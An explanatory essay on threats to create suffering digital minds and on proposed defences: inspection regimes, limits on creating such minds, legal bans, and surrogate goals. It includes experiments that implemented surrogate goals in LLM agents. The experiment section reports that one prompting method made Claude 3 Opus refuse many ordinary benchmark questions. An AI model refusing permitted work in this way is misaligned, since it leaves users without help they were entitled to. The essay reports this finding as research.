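Bostrom and Shulman propose that society should be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home. The rules might have to cover an AI's private thoughts, since an AI could create and abuse other minds within its own mind. No human law regulates private thoughts, and the power to do so would be frightening in the wrong hands.

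One proposed answer to the worry about privacy is a digital inspector that forgets everything except a crime. Alice could use an inspector to prove that her threat is real, but one that reports to the police would get her arrested. This makes the inspector useful for prevention as long as people can't alter it. If its code were published, Alice could build a version that reports only to her targets. Bob would then have to verify that her version was honest, which would be harder than trusting one run by the authorities.

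Even imperfect inspections can deter someone who only wants money. Suppose Alice would create victims only if Bob refused to pay, and there is a 10% chance that inspectors would then catch her and she would go to prison, which she minds as much as losing $10,000. This adds $1,000 to her expected cost of carrying out the threat, so making it is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 60%, instead of one third. If she had to create some victims beforehand to convince Bob, she would run this risk whether or not he paid, and could expect no profit even if he was certain to pay.

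These figures assume that inspectors can reach her computer and recognise what is on it. Cryptography may let her hide the minds, and an inspector who finds them faces the same question as Bob, whether the program can suffer at all. A threatener can also choose where to operate. If inspectors cover 95% of the world's hardware, a thief looking for the nearest computer will probably run into them, but Alice will rent space in the other 5%. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources lie in outer space, even if we count only the Solar System, and that existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework there. The aliens in the story chose such a location when they promised to build replacement spheres in the outer Solar System.

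### Limits on creating digital minds

Governments could also try to keep people from developing the minds these threats require. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, argues that they could do a lot without a universal ban, which would be difficult or impossible at present. It proposes measures based on "moral patiency markers", features such as continual learning or having a body that make an AI system more likely to matter for its own sake.

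One proposal is a tax that rises with the number of markers and perhaps with the scale of use. Another would make developers liable for mistreating digital minds and require them to carry insurance, which would cost less for systems with fewer markers. Governments could also require an evaluation before release, with further tests and a licence for any system above a certain probability of mattering morally. To get the licence, a developer might have to interview the system about its welfare or promise to preserve it instead of deleting it. These measures are meant to make companies prefer building systems without the markers. The essay compares partial prevention to vaccines, which are worth having even when they don't eliminate a disease.

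That comparison works for companies that might create suffering minds as a by-product of something useful, because they don't want the suffering and would be glad to avoid the tax. A threatener wants the suffering and won't apply for a licence, but the measures could still make her task harder indirectly. If companies learn to build useful AI without the markers, she can't copy a commercial system and mistreat it, and may herself have to develop a mind that can suffer. Inspectors would also have more reason to be suspicious of any such mind they found.

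The essay acknowledges that companies might game the rules by hiding the markers instead of removing them, which would lead people to misclassify and mistreat minds that matter. It would also help Alice, who could then copy an ordinary product that happened to be able to suffer. According to the essay, none of the proposed taxes, liability rules or subsidies is politically acceptable yet, so there is no experience to judge them by. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, from the same newsletter, favours preventing digital minds only while certain conditions hold. Threats would become easier once people lifted the restrictions, unless inspection had improved by then.

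### Would everyone accept a law against such threats?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. They therefore worry about threats even in a world with working laws.

Agreement on a ban might be hard to reach, because a self-regarding person has little to fear from threats by creation and may expect to profit from making them. If Bob proposes a ban, Alice can ask what she gets in return. He could pay her to sign and give up her power to threaten him, but others might then build up the same power in order to get paid. Even if everybody signed, a party that later became much stronger could decide it no longer needed the ban.

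Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about stability. They think AI could make institutions extremely durable, because people could make exact copies of minds that are committed to enforcing a treaty. They are less sure that AI would help people reach an agreement, because some negotiations fail when threatening to walk away is a good tactic for each side. Durability could also entrench bad rules, since later generations might find it almost impossible to change a founding agreement that permitted threats to create new victims.

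### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Deflection, the third defence, lets threats go ahead but makes them harmless. A surrogate goal is a harmless outcome that an agent comes to disvalue so that threateners will target it instead of what matters.

In Baumann's example, an agent wants to make money but cares more about staying alive, so somebody could threaten to kill it unless it pays. To avoid this, the agent gives itself a strong new desire that nobody ever make a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. If all goes well, the threatener will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. The agent may still pay, since it hates the sphere. But if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the sphere is made and nobody dies.

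This defence deliberately gives Baumann's agent the same kind of weakness that it protects against. Anyone with enough platinum can threaten the agent by threatening to make the sphere, just as anyone with enough pebbles can threaten the person who hates non-prime heaps. The agent will therefore keep losing money to extortion, and Baumann says that other measures are needed to prevent that.

Most people can't adopt a surrogate goal, such as hating a platinum sphere, just by deciding to. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to burning flags or holy books might count as surrogate goals, standing in for the success of a country or a religion, though he calls this debatable and doubts that anybody chose them deliberately. The idea is more practical for software, whose designers can choose its goals. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his money and decide how to respond to threats. He instructs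 it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as just as bad as her spending $500 to create suffering. If she threatens to burn the money instead, she has the same chance of being paid and risks the same $500, but nobody suffers if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat. If all threateners did this and 1% of resources were spent on executed threats, the world's value would be about 0.99 even when *r* is 100, instead of −0.01.

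### What a surrogate goal has to do

One of Baumann's requirements is that the surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so the agent can usually ignore them. But an agent that hates money being burnt might waste effort preventing house fires or protesting against an artist who burns banknotes. The designer could avoid this by making the goal dormant, so that the agent minds burnt money only when somebody burns it to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from honest trades, which is hard if a threatener claims to want the suffering for research.

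The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal and big enough to replace it. Otherwise, Alice might make a bigger threat by threatening to create suffering as well as burn money. Baumann therefore recommends a goal without an upper limit, such as one under which larger spheres are worse. Money has this property, since Alice can always threaten to burn more of it.

Threateners also have to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If Alice thinks Bob's agent is only pretending to care about burnt money, she will threaten to create suffering as before. But once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who finds out can use it to threaten the agent. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building AI systems with a surrogate goal from the start and letting others inspect them.

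This requirement conflicts with non-interference, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People learn what an agent values mainly from what it does. If Bob's agent donates to animal shelters every month but does nothing to stop money from being burnt, Alice will conclude that it cares about animals and not about burnt money. The agent could convince her by spending something on fire prevention, but that would be a waste by Bob's values. Baumann hopes that transparent AI systems would avoid this trade-off, because others could read their goals directly.

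Finally, the surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener than before. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may ignore it or punish the agent for adopting it. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will receive more threats. The platinum sphere would therefore be a poor choice for Bob. A solid one would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, far more platinum than Alice could afford, so she would go back to threatening to create suffering. A mining company might find threats more attractive, because it could melt the sphere down again and sell the metal.

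Burning money is better, since $500 is the same amount whatever Alice does with it, but it isn't quite neutral either. Earlier, Alice needed a 71% chance of payment because a court or an angry dog lover might take $2,000 from her. Burning her own money may be legal and would anger hardly anyone, so a one-third chance is enough again. Bob's agent would lose the protection that public outrage had given him. The agent could make up for this by minding burnt money a little less, but then Alice might decide to risk the outrage after all.

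Private information makes the balance harder to strike. Suppose Bob thinks suffering costs Alice $5 per being-year, but she has secretly found a way to create it for $2. Her $500 now buys 250 being-years, which Bob would count as a $250,000 loss, while his agent still treats $500 of burnt money as a $100,000 loss, so she will threaten to create suffering. Bob can guard against this by telling the agent to treat burnt money as two and a half times as bad. But then a threatener without Alice's secret can cause the original $100,000 loss by burning only $200, and needs only a one-in-six chance of payment. Baumann accepts that the more reliably a surrogate goal attracts threats, the worse the target's bargaining position becomes.

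### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They tested whether a language model could respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate scenarios and then corrected them by hand, ending up with 101. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to say whether the target should give in, and the researchers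 collected 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often it would recommend doing so.

The researchers first had to write detailed instructions to get behaviour worth studying. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest this may be because, in the text models learn from, people who make strange threats usually have some reason to think the threats will work.

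They then compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it or GPT-4 had answered the ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step method asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
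- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training in rewriting threats.

A model with a surrogate goal may be less willing to give in if it knows nobody will get hurt, and threateners would then have a reason to return to real threats. The three-step method addresses this weakness by using separate conversations, so the model that makes the decision sees only the ordinary threat and doesn't know that the actual one was harmless.

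Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. This order was the same for all the models the researchers compared. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting tasks that it gave usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

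To look for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which someone could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference here. The table gives the approximate change in how often models chose to save the money.

| Method | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
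| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour the three-step method because fine-tuning matched ordinary responses only slightly better and had larger side effects.

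GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were all at least two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the researchers had done the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better or be more likely to refuse all threats, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

The experiment also differs from Bob's situation. The models were told to work only for the person under threat and to ignore everyone else's values, so none acted for an impartial altruist, and there was no real threatener. The results suggest that an agent can treat two kinds of threat alike, but they don't show that anyone would choose to make the harmless kind. The researchers propose measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat.

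### Objections to surrogate goals

If Bob's agent minds burnt money and suffering equally, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats to create suffering. For example, if it pays half the time when she threatens to burn money but only 45% of the time when she threatens to create suffering, she can expect to make $250 from the first threat and $175 from the second. The risk is that a threatener who hasn't heard about the surrogate goal, or doesn't understand it, will threaten to create suffering anyway, and the agent will refuse more often than before.

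Impartial altruists face an extra difficulty because they all care about the same thing. Alice can threaten ten of them with the same hundred beings for $500. If each has a different surrogate goal, she would have to pay for ten harmless acts to threaten them all, so she does better by using the beings. Baumann discusses the same problem in a family whose members all want one person to survive. He concludes that people should share a surrogate goal if, and only if, they share the original one. The altruists might all settle on burning money because it is an obvious choice. But each may be tempted to pick something unusual so that fewer threats are aimed at him, and Baumann doesn't know how to solve this.

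Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a similar device and argued that it fails because an agent wouldn't want to keep it. Once the agent really hates platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats about spheres as it once had to protect its life. It might adopt a second surrogate to shield the first, or delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new values, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. He thinks an updateless agent avoids the problem because it never has to change its values. It takes threats about spheres seriously because that policy is best by its original values.

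It may also be unclear what it means to treat two threats alike. In the experiments, the target could only give in or refuse. Bob might respond to Alice's real threat by calling the police or trying to rescue the beings, but neither response makes sense when she threatens to burn her own banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same problem with a target who could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and leave it to future work.

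Baumann mentions a more ambitious version, in which the agent treats something good as bad. Bob's agent could disvalue the creation of a hundred very happy beings when somebody creates them to carry out a threat. If the agent refused Alice's demand, she would have to make the world better by Bob's values to carry out her threat. Baumann thinks this version is particularly fragile, and the agent would need a reliable way to recognise threats so that it didn't oppose creating happy beings in general.

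He also suggests that Bob's agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then commit to refusing threats. Any punishment for that commitment should then also fall on the surrogate, so Alice would burn her money to punish Bob instead of harming a hundred beings.
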